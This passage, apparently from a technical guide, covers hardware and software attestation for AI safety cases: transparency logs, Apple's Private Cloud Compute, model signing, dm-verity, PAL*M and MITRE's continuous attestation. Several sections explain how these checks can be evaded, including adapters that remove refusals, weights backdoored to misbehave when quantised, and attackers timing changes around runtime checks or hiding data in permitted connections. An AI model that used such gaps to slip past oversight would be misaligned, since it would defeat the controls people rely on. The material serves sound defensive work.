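To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies H(d) and the combined digest of a and b. The verifier computes H(c), combines it with H(d) and then with the other digest, and checks that the result is the root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs 20 digests, because 2^20 is just over a million. Deleting or changing any entry would change the root. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

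The log's operator could keep two versions of the log and show one to auditors and the other to a victim, so independent observers compare the root hashes they have received. Somebody also has to inspect the entries, because the log can include digests of bad firmware. An entry is most useful when the firmware comes from a reproducible build, because outsiders can then check which source code produced it.

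### What Apple publishes about Private Cloud Compute

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It was trying to show that not even its own staff could read users' data. That claim is about privacy rather than model safety, but to support it Apple had to let outsiders identify the software on its servers.

In 2024, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* announcement promised a transparency log with the measurements of all code that runs on the service, and public copies of every production software image. These copies include the bootloader and the security processor's firmware in unencrypted form. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a logged release, so Apple cannot process the request with unlogged software unless the attestation fails.

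Apple allowed itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a release could handle requests for that long before anyone outside Apple had examined it. The digest is on record from the first day, so the delay does not affect identifying the software, but it does delay any claim that outsiders have checked it. Apple also committed to publishing only some of the security-critical source code, so researchers have to work mostly from compiled programs, which is slower.

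Researchers can examine the releases on their own computers. According to *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's tools let them check the log's consistency, download the programs in each release, start a release in a virtual machine and modify it. Apple supplies demonstration models for these experiments.

The original PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs (Help Net Security, *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*, 2026), which are much closer to the hardware other companies use to run frontier models. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple counts every component, from firmware to application code, as part of the trusted computing base and promises to publish all the binaries.

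Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the fleet. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, Apple bases the attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker with one vendor's secret key could not forge the whole attestation. Titan, one of the chips involved, is described by Google Cloud as the root of trust for the boot process. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer and describe them in a later update to its security guide.

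The servers must also be the ones Apple thinks they are. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) records that Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over the PCC provisioning system for the year to April 2026, which is attestation in the accounting sense.

Outside inspection has found at least one serious fault. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private* that Apple paid the researcher Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding a flaw, since fixed, that made tampered test servers attest in the same way as clean ones.

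### Independent reviews of closed firmware

Unlike Apple, most manufacturers do not publish their firmware. OCP started its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme in 2023 so that approved outside reviewers could examine firmware without the manufacturer making it public. In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) explain the procedure from the point of view of NCC Group, an approved reviewer.

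The reviewer starts with a threat model and works within one of three scopes, each including the one before. In scope 1, the reviewer looks for flaws that would let an attacker compromise a component. Scope 2 adds the interaction between components, and scope 3 adds resistance to physical attack. In one scope 2 review, NCC Group found an unclear boundary between a device's main system and its new trusted execution environment, which would have let an attacker use one to break into the other. After a review, the manufacturer fixes what it can, and the reviewer tests again.

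A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result. The manufacturer decides whether the reviewer may publish the short-form report, but cannot claim an endorsement unless it is published. Manufacturers with embarrassing results have a reason to keep them private, although Microsoft has praised the programme for making short-form results accessible to the whole community. An auditor should therefore read the report, including its scope and any open issues, and not just note that a review took place.

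An endorsement applies to one combination of product and firmware, so an endorsement of release 1.2 does not cover release 1.3. After an update, the reviewer examines the changes and issues a new endorsement. If the endorsement includes the firmware's digest, a verifier can check that it matches the digest in an attestation report and establish that the server is running the reviewed release.

S.A.F.E. originally had no list of what a secure device should do. OCP added one in January 2026 with version 1.0 of S.O.L.I.D., a set of requirements for each type of device, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

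Management controller firmware ships as a single signed image, as engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense point out in the programme that CHIPS Alliance (2026), an open-hardware group, published for OCP's October summit. Changing one small package changes the digest of the whole image, so a verifier cannot tell which part changed. The engineers propose logging each package separately and measuring it separately at start-up. An auditor could then see, for example, that an overnight update had replaced only a web server.

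### Caliptra, an open root of trust

The code that measures everything else is usually closed too. Caliptra, a root of trust that chip designers can build into processors, GPUs and storage devices, is an exception because its developers publish the specification, hardware design and firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project and decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the hardware design in October 2025, and the project has since been working on version 2.2.

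The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* 2.1 specification requires the surrounding chip to send measurements of its startup code and configuration to Caliptra. The configuration includes whether debugging is enabled. Caliptra stores the measurements and signs them with a key unique to the device.

This arrangement leaves Caliptra dependent on the chip around it. The specification lists manipulated measurements from the chip as a threat but lists no mitigation for it. A reader of the published design also cannot tell whether the factory built exactly that design, and the specification leaves manufacturing security to the chip makers.

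Caliptra's openness has allowed outsiders to check it. NCC Group reviewed its permanent start-up code and firmware under the S.A.F.E. programme, whose testing methods NCC Group had helped define. Flaws can remain after such a review or be introduced in later versions. *CVE-2026-11835*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, records a flaw in the 2.1 firmware.

### Closed firmware that matches its signed reference value

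Suppose server B's GPU firmware exactly matches the manufacturer's signed manifest, but nobody outside the company has read the source code. Whether the match is sufficient evidence depends on what the safety case uses it to support.

Matching digests are good evidence that servers A and B had the same firmware. Identical firmware on identical hardware with the same settings should behave the same way, whether or not anyone has reviewed its code. The exception is firmware with a hidden trigger, such as a date or a signal, which could have behaved perfectly during the March tests and still behave differently in June with the same digest.

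If the firmware's digest matches the manufacturer's reference value, that is good evidence that the firmware is authentic but much weaker evidence that the GPU's reports about itself can be trusted. The firmware is part of the trusted computing base, and it can have a flaw even if its digest is correct. Trusting those reports therefore depends on the manufacturer's competence and honesty, which the safety case should state as an assumption. It should not claim that the firmware is sound merely because it is authentic.

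A S.A.F.E. report on the same release would support the assumption. A transparency log would give some assurance that the manufacturer had not made a special version for this operator. A second root of trust from another vendor would help only if it measured the firmware independently, since otherwise it could sign the same false value as the first.

This assumption could be acceptable in many safety cases. A GPU maker has little to gain from helping an AI developer misrepresent a filter threshold, and being caught would be ruinous. A government that suspected the manufacturer's home country of interfering with the chips would trust the same evidence less.

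### A fleet with only snapshots

An operator might have 5,000 servers that have been in service for two years and for which nobody kept reference values on arrival. Trzupek describes this problem for hospital scanners, which may have been in use for years and cannot simply go offline. He proposes recording golden (reference) values once, "in a known-good state". But recording values from a machine already in use does not show that its state is good, so somebody has to establish that first.

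The operator can begin by comparing servers of the same model. If 4,990 report one digest and ten report another, the ten need an explanation, which may be just a missed update. This comparison will not expose an implant that reached every server through the same supplier.

It is better to ask the manufacturer for signed digests of the releases it has shipped. If one matches the snapshot, the operator can use the signed value instead, and the machine's unknown history matters much less. Signed digests may not be available for old or discontinued parts.

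For those parts, engineers can take some servers out of service, read the firmware directly from the memory chips and compare it with a trusted copy from the manufacturer, if one survives. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 servers have an implant and engineers check 300 at random. They have about a 5% chance of missing every affected server. If an attacker altered only one server, the same check has a 6% chance of finding it. Sampling can therefore support a claim about the fleet, but not about the particular server that runs the model.

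A snapshot from June supports only the claim that a machine has not changed since June. If nobody measured server A in March and someone has updated it since, a new measurement cannot show which firmware the testers used. The operator may have maintenance records that list the installed version, but attestation was supposed to replace the operator's own account. It may be easier to rerun the affected tests and store an attestation report with the results.

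## When two copies count as the same model

Operators normally install firmware exactly as the manufacturer released it, so an unexpected digest is a reason for suspicion. With model weights, a new digest is often innocent, because engineers routinely repackage, compress and retrain a model between its tests and its release. An auditor who finds that server B's weights have a different digest from server A's therefore has to ask in what sense the two might still be the same model:

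- **Identical bytes:** the two copies match bit for bit.
- **Known derivation:** someone made one copy from the other by a known step, such as quantisation with a particular tool.
- **Identical behaviour:** the two copies give the same replies to the same inputs.

An attestation report can directly show only whether two copies have identical bytes. A signed record of a conversion can show that one copy was derived from the other, but somebody has to create that record while the conversion runs. No digest can show that two different sets of weights behave identically. Testing cannot prove it either, because testers cannot try every input and a backdoor might affect only replies to prompts that contain a rare phrase. Even identical weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines because the machines' arithmetic differs slightly.

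Safety evidence is nearly always about behaviour. A safety case uses identical bytes as a proxy for similar behaviour, because the same weights with the same settings should behave much as they did in the tests. If the bytes differ, the case needs another reason to expect similar behaviour.

### Which files make up a model

Large models usually come as dozens of weight files, along with a configuration file that describes the model's structure and a *tokenizer*, which converts text to and from the numbers the model works with. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a common format for signing all these files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the publisher lists every file and its digest in a model manifest, then signs the whole list once. The signature is in a separate file,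 so the publisher does not have to alter or repackage the model.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, warns against signing each file separately. If a publisher did that, an operator could combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine tokenizer from another, and both signatures would be valid.

To check a model, the verifier validates the signature, computes the digest of each file on disk and confirms that every file matches the manifest. Because each file has its own digest, a computer can hash several at once, and a user who needs only one of the formats in a release can check only the files in that format. For extremely large files, the coalition suggests hashing portions separately. A digest of the finished list of digests gives the model a single identifier, which a safety case could cite.

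NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. A valid signature shows who listed the files, but the coalition notes that it does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can also sign a statement about a model with a given digest, such as its score on a test. The coalition leaves it to users to decide whose statements to believe and to stop trusting anyone who signs a false one. A developer could sign the result of the March hacking tests, and an auditor would then know which model the result concerned and who had vouched for it.

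An insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, so the coalition recommends signing it as early as possible. It also recommends checking the signature immediately before loading the weights into memory. Even then, a hostile hypervisor could alter the disk after the check but before the program reads the weights (Tinfoil, 2026).

### Checking weights as they load

One solution is to copy all the weights into protected memory and hash them there, but this can be slow. In experiments in *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), hashing a 15 GB model took about 27 seconds. At that rate, hashing Kimi K2, a large open model of 554 GB, would take about 17 minutes, although hashing several files at once would shorten this.

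A *hash tree* lets a computer check each block of a file as it reads that block. It has the same structure as the tree in a transparency log, but with blocks of data instead of log entries. Suppose a file of weights has four blocks, with the digests 214, 530, 076 and 849, and the hash function is the three-digit one from the measured boot example. That function joins two values and returns the remainder after division by 997.

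1. Blocks 1 and 2 give 214530, which leaves 175.
2. Blocks 3 and 4 give 076849, which leaves 080.
3. The two results give 175080, which leaves 605. This is the *root digest*.

The developer publishes 605. When a server reads block 3, it hashes the block to get 076, joins this with the stored digest 849 to get 080, then joins the stored 175 with 080 to get 605, the published value. This verifies block 3 without reading any other block. If someone had altered block 3 so that its digest was 391, the server would have computed 028 and then 553 instead of 605, and rejected the block.

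Only the root digest needs protection. The other digests can be stored on the same untrusted disk as the weights, because false ones would not hash to the published root.

The Linux component *dm-verity* performs this check on every read from a read-only disk, and Android has used it to protect its system files since 2013. It groups 128 digests at a time instead of two, so even a 140 GB model, with about 34 million blocks of 4 KB, needs a tree of only four levels. Each block's digest is 32 bytes, so the tree is about 0.8% of the model's size.

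Tinfoil applies dm-verity to model weights with a tool called Modelwrap. The tool downloads an exact revision of a model from Hugging Face and packs it into a read-only disk image with a hash tree. The tree's root digest goes into the configuration file that Tinfoil publishes for each release. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the kernel's command line includes the digest of that file, so the launch digest covers the weights indirectly. If a block doesn't match the hash tree, the program that serves the model gets a read error instead of the data.

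Tinfoil has published the code as *modelwrap* (2026), so anyone can repeat the process for a public model and compare root digests. If the weights are private, customers can tell only whether the root digest has changed since their last visit. An auditor with access to the weights could compute the digest and confirm that it belongs to the model the developer tested.

In Tinfoil's measurements, loading a model from a fast drive took about 80% longer with the dm-verity check. The model is normally loaded only when the server starts. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, so it does not delay replies but also cannot detect later changes.

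### Authenticated encryption

Spina and colleagues prefer a different method in their MITRE draft because weight files can exceed 100 GB and they consider hashing them at boot too slow. Their method is *authenticated encryption*, which encrypts a file and also uses the secret key to compute a short value called a *tag*:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them with the tag.
2. A key server sends the key to a machine only after the machine has passed attestation.
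3. The machine decrypts the weights and recomputes the tag. If anyone without the key has altered the file, the tags will differ and the machine will reject it.

A machine that stores its weights encrypted has to decrypt them anyway, so checking the authentication tag adds little time. Spina and colleagues write that this check gives the same assurance of integrity as hashing, which is true against attackers who don't have the key. But a developer who has the key can encrypt a different model with it, and that model will pass the check. An old version encrypted with the same key will also pass, unless the developer has tied a version number to the tag.

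The auditor therefore needs a digest as well as a successful decryption. Spina and colleagues recommend recording a digest of the *encrypted* files as attestation evidence, but encrypting the same weights again with a new key would change that digest. To compare servers A and B, an auditor should ask for the digest of the decrypted weights. The draft also calls for a signed manifest of the weights, tokenizer and configuration, which shows who published them.

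| Method | When the check happens | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model manifest | Whenever someone runs it, ideally just before loading | The files matched the signer's list at that moment |
| Hash tree with dm-verity | At every read from the disk | Each block came from the disk image with the attested root digest |
| Authenticated encryption | During decryption | Someone with the key encrypted the file, and nobody without the key has altered it |

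### Repackaged, adapted and compressed copies

The methods above can show that two copies differ, but not whether the difference matters to a safety case. That depends on the change:

| Change since the tests | Do the weight files' digests change? | Does the safety evidence carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, divided into different files | Yes | Yes, once someone has compared the weights |
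| Different tokenizer | No | Not without further checks |
| Adapter added when the model loads | No | No |
| Quantised copy | Yes | In part, with evidence about the effect of quantisation |
| Fine-tuned successor | Yes | No |

**Different files.** An operator might regroup 30 weight files into 15 to suit its storage. This changes every file's digest, the manifest and the root digest, but none of the weights. All the safety evidence carries over to the new copy once somebody has shown that the operator changed only how the weights are grouped into files. An engineer can show this by loading both copies and comparing them one *tensor* (a named array of weights) at a time.

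A developer who expects operators to repackage a model could also publish a digest for each tensor, computed from its name, shape, number format and contents. These digests would stay the same however an operator divided the model into files. An OMS manifest lists files instead, so whoever repackages the model has to sign a new manifest.

**Tokenizer.** Suppose the March tokenizer turned "password" into a single number and the June one splits it into "pass" and "word". The same weights then receive different input and may produce a different reply. Tokenizer files often also contain the template that marks which text came from the user, and a mistake in that template could make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A digest of the weights alone would be the same for both versions, which is a good reason to use a manifest that covers every file.

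The developer can partly check the effect without running the model, by putting all the March prompts through both tokenizers and comparing the resulting numbers. If the numbers match, and both tokenizers turn the model's stored outputs into the same text, the March results still apply. The developer would still need to examine what changed in the tokenizer, because customers will send prompts that were not in the tests.

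**Adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. In a common method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights stay fixed. If part of the model multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted version multiplies it by

W + BA

where A and B are much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With B at 4,096 by 16 and A at 16 by 4,096, the adapter has only 131,072, which is less than 1% as many. Even so, an adapter of this size can train a model out of refusing harmful requests.

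The developer therefore has to test the model and adapter together. A verifier that checks only the files on the original manifest could miss an adapter stored elsewhere, so the attestation report needs to include the adapter's digest or identify a program that cannot load one. An operator can also merge the adapter into the model by saving W + BA as the new weights. This changes the weight files' digests, but the merged model behaves like the original plus the adapter, apart from rounding.

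**Quantised copies.** Server B's 4-bit copy has different digests from the 16-bit original. Four bits allow only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, both 0.137 and 0.112 become 0.1, so nobody can recover the original from the copy. To check where a copy came from, an auditor can quantise the tested original again with the same tool, settings and sample data, then compare the digests. As with a reproducible build, this works only if the tool gives the same result every time.

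A matching digest would show that server B's copy came from the tested model, but not how rounding had affected its behaviour. Evidence about refusals would need more retesting than evidence that the model cannot hack. It is also risky to assume that rounding can only weaken a model, because someone can deliberately choose weights that make it behave well at 16 bits and badly at 4.

Some serving programs can quantise a model while loading it. If one did, dm-verity would correctly verify the 16-bit file, but the GPU would run a version that nobody had tested. The auditor would have to check the program's settings to detect this.

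**Fine-tuned successors.** Fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour, so test results should not carry over from the earlier model. A small amount of training can add an ability or weaken refusals, so the size of the change is a poor guide to its importance. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends *signature chaining*, in which each new model's signature links to the model it came from. An auditor can use the chain to decide which earlier failures to test for again. If someone finds a backdoor in an early model, the developer can also use the chain to find the models derived from it.

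### Recording how one model came from another

An auditor usually cannot confirm a fine-tuned model's origin by repeating the training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) notes that training twice with the same code and data can give different weights. The alternative is to have hardware record the training as it happens.

Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Millet at Mithril Security, a start-up. Their organisations built a proof of concept called AICert, which used a server's TPM. After a measured boot, the machine recorded digests of the training procedure, the data and the finished weights, and the TPM signed the result. Someone with a copy of the data could hash it and check that it was the data the developer claimed to have used.

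AICert covered only fine-tuning, and it required public data and a Microsoft Azure account. When Aguirre and Millet published it, no third party had audited it and nobody had tested its robustness. They wrote that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning had introduced no backdoors, but they also listed detecting poisoned models and data as future work. The second statement is more accurate, because a digest can show which dataset the developer used, but someone still has to examine that dataset for harmful examples.

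### PAL\*M

In January 2026, Chantasantitam and colleagues, from three universities in Canada, Finland and Sweden, published a system that can attest much more than fine-tuning. PAL\*M runs inside a confidential virtual machine and, for each operation, signs digests of what went in and what came out:

| Operation | What the digests cover |
|---|---|
| Preparing a dataset | The dataset before and after |
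| Calculating dataset statistics | The dataset and the result |
| Training | Data, model structure, settings, tokenizer and trained model |
| Fine-tuning, quantisation or pruning | The model before and after, tokenizer, settings, type of operation, and any adapter or dataset |
| Evaluation | Model, tokenizer, test set and score |
| Answering a prompt | Prompt, reply, model and tokenizer, plus the earlier conversation in a chat session |

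The software hashes the inputs as it loads them, performs the operation and hashes the outputs. If it uses a GPU, it also gets an attestation report from the GPU. It then puts the hashes in the processor's own report, in a free-data field that works like REPORT_DATA on an AMD chip. The processor's report also includes a measurement of the virtual machine, so a verifier can identify the program that did the hashing.

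For a safety case, the evaluation record is probably the most useful. It would tie the March score to one set of weights, one tokenizer and one test set without making any of them public. A quantisation record could then show that server B's 4-bit copy came from those weights. But the list of digests for inference has no separate entry for an adapter, so a verifier would need to know whether the model's digest included any adapter in use.

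Training data caused a difficulty because a large dataset may not fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from an untrusted disk in random order. Someone could alter the disk between hashing and use, and an ordinary running digest would depend on the order in which the records were read. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it is read, multiplies the hashes together, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. If three records had the hashes 3, 5 and 7 and the prime were 11, the product would be 105 and the remainder 6 in any order. Each hash also includes the record's position in the dataset, so a verifier can detect if someone supplied record 7 when the program requested record 3.

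Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and an Intel processor using TDX, Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP. They compared each operation with and without PAL\*M on the same protected machine. The times below are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, except in the training and dataset rows. The training test used the much smaller GPT-2, and the tests in both rows used a collection of books.

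| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, data on disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning, data on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Quantisation | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5.1% |
| Multiple-choice evaluation, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| Chat session | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |
| Single-prompt inference | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
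| Dataset statistics, data on disk | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |

The paper reports an overhead below 11% for common operations. It calculates overhead as a share of the longer running time, which gives smaller percentages than those in the table. Even by that method, the evaluation and chat session in the table slightly exceed 11%. The overhead was much lower when the data fitted in memory, with the same evaluation taking only 2.6% longer.

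Most of the extra time for a single prompt went into hashing the model, which took about as long for one prompt as for a whole chat session. A server that hashed its model once and kept the model in protected memory could spread that time over many customers.

The largest model in these tests was about 15 GB and ran on one GPU, whereas a frontier model needs many. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work. They assume that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works correctly, and they exclude physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from traces such as timing. They used a program called Tamarin to prove security properties of the protocol in a simplified model of the system, not in the code itself.

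A developer could also run an operation many times and submit only the record it liked best. For inference, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers publish short-lived nonces or ask for records of whole chat sessions. The same problem could affect evaluations whose scores vary from run to run, since a genuine record of one run does not show how many others there were.

### Release gates

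Signed records are useful only if somebody checks them before deployment. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic *promotion gate* that examines a model before it enters a training, fine-tuning or deployment environment. The gate checks signed claims about how the developer trained the model and how others may use it. Each claim is tied to the model's digest, so nobody can reuse one model's records for another.

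The training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings and hardware. The release claims include the file format, any embedded code, security scan results, an evaluation summary and the permissions the model needs. The gate allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine, and records the reasons.

Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads a third-party model with no identified signer, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the organisation then loads the model in a sandbox and sees an unexpected network connection, the gate can block the model.

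The March 2026 paper is a four-page proposal with a plan for testing the gate but no measurements yet. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle backdoors may get through, because static checks cannot fully detect them. They also list only basic evaluations, such as tests for obvious faults, so a developer would have to add the dangerous-capability tests that its safety case relies on.

With that addition, a gate could require test results for a model's exact digest before the model enters service. The gate would have stopped server B's 4-bit copy until somebody had tested it or approved a reason for relying on the earlier results, but it would not have prevented an engineer from adding an adapter to the running server a week later.

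## Runtime configuration and changes after start-up

An engineer can change a model's behaviour by adding an adapter to a running server, without touching any file that a release gate has checked. Changing many ordinary settings can have the same effect, including the filter threshold in the invented example. Before an auditor can rely on attestation to catch such changes, someone has to work out where each setting is stored and who can change it.

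### Where the settings are

| When or where it is set | Setting | How it can change the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at start-up | Filter program and its rules | A weaker filter blocks fewer harmful requests |
| Fixed at start-up | Quantisation while loading | The GPU may run a version that nobody tested |
| Fixed at start-up | Permission to load adapters | An adapter can train away refusals |
| Changed while running | Filter threshold on an administrator's page | A higher threshold lets more requests through |
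| Changed while running | System prompt and sampling settings sent with a request | The same weights may give different replies |
| Changed while running | Tool permissions that a user grants during a session | The model can delete files or send messages as well as write text |
| Outside the attested machine | Firewall rules | They determine whether the model can reach the internet |
| Outside the attested machine | Request router | It determines which model answers |
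| Outside the attested machine | Request limits for each account | They determine how many attempts a user gets |

Request limits matter because a model's replies to the same request vary at random. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent, a user who sends the request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). If a separate gateway enforces the limit, the model server's attestation report will look the same whether the limit is 3 requests or 3,000.

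The same setting can belong in different rows in different systems. For example, a developer can store the system prompt in a file that the server reads only at start-up, let customers send it with each request, or have a gateway on another machine add it. The first option is the easiest to attest, but the developer has to restart the server to change the prompt.

### How to measure a configuration file

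A program can measure its own settings in three steps:

1. It reads the configuration file into memory.
2. It hashes that copy and extends a TPM register with the digest, or puts the digest in a field such as REPORT_DATA.
3. It applies the settings from the same copy.

The Linux kernel can also hash files itself. Its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes chosen files as programs load them and adds the digests to a log. In their MITRE draft, Spina and colleagues use IMA to measure *guardrails*, the filters and instructions meant to keep a model's behaviour within limits. IMA hashes the files that contain system prompts, filter rules and safety policies, and the verifier compares the digests with approved ones. Some developers write these rules into the application's source code instead, and then only the digest of the whole container image (the application packaged with its libraries)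 covers them. Spina and colleagues recommend separate files, so that an auditor can tell a changed filter from a changed web page.

Configuration files with the same settings can have different digests. For example, "Threshold: 0.5" and "threshold: 0.50" can mean the same thing, but they produce different digests. A more serious problem is that the settings in use can change while the file's digest stays the same. Many programs let a start-up option override the configuration file, so the file on server B could still contain 0.5, with the right digest, while the filter used 0.7. A program can avoid both problems by combining the settings from all sources, writing them out in a standard form and measuring the output.

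The program can put a number such as a threshold directly in the signed record, rather than its digest. The auditor could then accept any threshold up to 0.5, whereas a digest would only let them check for an exact match. A digest would not keep the threshold secret either, because anyone could hash every value from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched. A digest works better for a long, confidential system prompt.

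Some commercial services already measure configuration, including one from the AI company Cohere that runs the model inside a trusted execution environment. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the platform measures runtime configuration at start-up, along with firmware, the kernel, the program that serves the model and the state of the GPU. Cohere publishes the approved values in signed policies, and software on the customer's side won't connect if the measurements don't match.

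### Code and settings that escape measurement

IMA works best on compiled programs and on files that do not change. Much AI software is written in Python, an interpreted language. When a Python program starts, the executable that the kernel loads is the interpreter, which then reads the program as text. If IMA measures only executables, it records the same digest whichever script runs. Engineers can configure it to measure scripts too, but a Python program can also download code, or assemble it in memory, and run it without saving a file.

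*Just-in-time compilation* causes a similar problem. The compiler produces machine code while the program is running, often for the specific GPU, and that code may exist only in memory. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that IMA may miss both kinds of code and recommend also monitoring the program's behaviour.

Attestation can miss settings that a server fetches remotely. Suppose a server's configuration file contains a web address from which the server fetches new filter rules every five minutes. The file's digest covers the address but not the rules, so someone who edits the rules at that address can weaken the filter on every server in the fleet without changing any digest. To prevent this, the server's program can reject rules that the developer has not signed and record the digest of each new version before applying it. The auditor can rely on that record if somebody has examined the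 program.

Documents that a model looks up while answering also influence its output. The MITRE draft calls for a signed list of approved sources and treats a connection to any other source as a violation. The list can include digests of fixed document collections, but if an approved source is a live database, somebody can still change its contents without changing the list.

### The gap between measurement and use

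A measurement records a setting at one moment, but the program uses the setting later, sometimes only a fraction of a second later. Security engineers call this weakness *time of check to time of use*. If a program hashes a configuration file and then opens the file again to read the settings, an attacker can swap the file in between. The program can prevent this by reading the file once, then hashing and using that same copy, as in the steps above.

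On a server that nobody restarts, the gap between the start-up measurements and the current configuration can last for months. Frequent attestation does not necessarily help, because a new nonce shows only that the signature is recent, not that the measurements are. On Cohere's AMD machines, the customer's software sends a new nonce each time it fetches an encryption key, and on its Intel machines the signed results expire after a few minutes. Cohere writes that the result therefore reflects the current state of the environment, but this is true only for settings that the machine has measured again since start-up.

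One remedy is to make the program unable to change its settings while running. An engineer who wants a different threshold then has to restart the server, which produces a new measurement. This is easy to audit but awkward for a company that needs to tighten a filter quickly during an attack.

Alternatively, the program can allow changes but extend a register with each new setting before applying it. In the three-digit example, the register held 606 after the approved boot. Suppose the higher threshold has the digest 070 and the original one has 050. Raising the threshold takes the register to 891 (the remainder of 606070 divided by 997). Restoring the original threshold later takes the register to 729, not back to 606, so the changes remain detectable and the event log can be used to identify them. AMD's launch digest is final once the virtual machine has started, so an AMD machine needs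 a virtual TPM to keep this kind of record. Cohere's AMD machines have one.

Both remedies depend on the program behaving as designed. An attacker who has taken over the kernel could change the threshold directly in memory without the program recording it.

### MITRE's continuous attestation

Spina and colleagues wrote their draft, dated May 2026, because most attestation checks a machine only once, usually at boot. They propose collecting evidence throughout the machine's working life, in three layers:

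| Layer | What the verifier wants to know | Examples of what it checks | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this genuine protected hardware with approved firmware? | Signed hardware report, minimum versions, debugging disabled | Pass, fail |
| Image | Did the machine load the intended software? | Container digests, signatures, guardrail files, model weights | Pass, fail |
| Runtime | Has anything compromised the software since it started? | Kernel tables, new programs, network connections | Pass, alert, fail |

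The runtime layer has two parts. The first checks the kernel for tampering, for example by hashing the table that maps programs' requests to kernel functions and comparing the result with the value at boot. The second monitors the application by comparing new processes and outgoing connections with lists of permitted ones, and by checking for unusual patterns in programs' requests to the kernel.

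The draft recommends runtime checks every 60 seconds. Operators can change this interval but must disclose it. An auditor or other authorised party should also be able to request a check at any time. If a machine stops reporting, the draft recommends failing it after twice the interval, or two minutes by default. A server handling 50 requests a second would answer 3,000 requests between checks at the default interval. An attacker who changed a kernel table for 20 seconds and then restored it would have a two-in-three chance of avoiding a once-a-minute check.

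The machine's overall verdict is a failure if any layer fails, an alert if no layer fails but at least one produces an alert, and a pass otherwise. After a failure, the key server withdraws the keys the machine needs to decrypt data, and the draft recommends replacing the machine instead of repairing it in place.

An operator may choose not to use some layers, and these do not count towards the verdict. A machine with only the platform and image layers can therefore pass without any check of its behaviour since start-up. Operators have to disclose which layers are active, and an auditor should read that list before the verdict.

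The draft puts the program that checks the evidence inside the protected area or next to it, so that only a signed verdict leaves the machine. This keeps private data on the machine and avoids sending gigabytes of memory contents across a network every minute. For a safety case, a bare "pass" is weak evidence, because it shows only that the machine matched someone's list of approved values. Spina and colleagues suggest also measuring the checking program's policy, so that an auditor with a copy of that policy could see what a pass allowed.

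### What the three layers would miss

Suppose the engineer at server B raises the threshold through an administrator's page, and the program keeps the new value only in memory. The platform layer passes because the firmware is unchanged. The image layer also passes because its guardrail check covers the files as the program loaded them. The runtime layer detects no new process or unusual connection, so the machine continues to pass every minute with the wrong threshold.

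The draft puts cases like this out of scope. It excludes attacks that change only data, such as flipping the variable that marks a user as an administrator, and treats them as faults in the application. Spina and colleagues are open about several other blind spots:

- An attacker inside the protected area can redirect kernel functions through the kernel's own debugging features, which the basic checks do not inspect.
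- Malicious software that behaves like the normal application will not trigger an alert.
- An attacker can hide stolen data in connections that the operator permits.
- Monitoring of what happens inside the GPU depends on the manufacturer, and no standard for it exists yet.
- Detecting gradual changes in a model's replies is left to outside tools.

The quality of the list of normal behaviour also depends on the period in which the operator compiled it. In a "learn mode", the system logs deviations without failing the machine, so that operators can adjust the list before enforcing it. If a harmful connection was already common during that period, somebody might add it to the list.

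The document is still a draft for public review and lists a reference implementation as future work. It gives no figures for how many attacks the three layers would catch or how many false alarms they would raise.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

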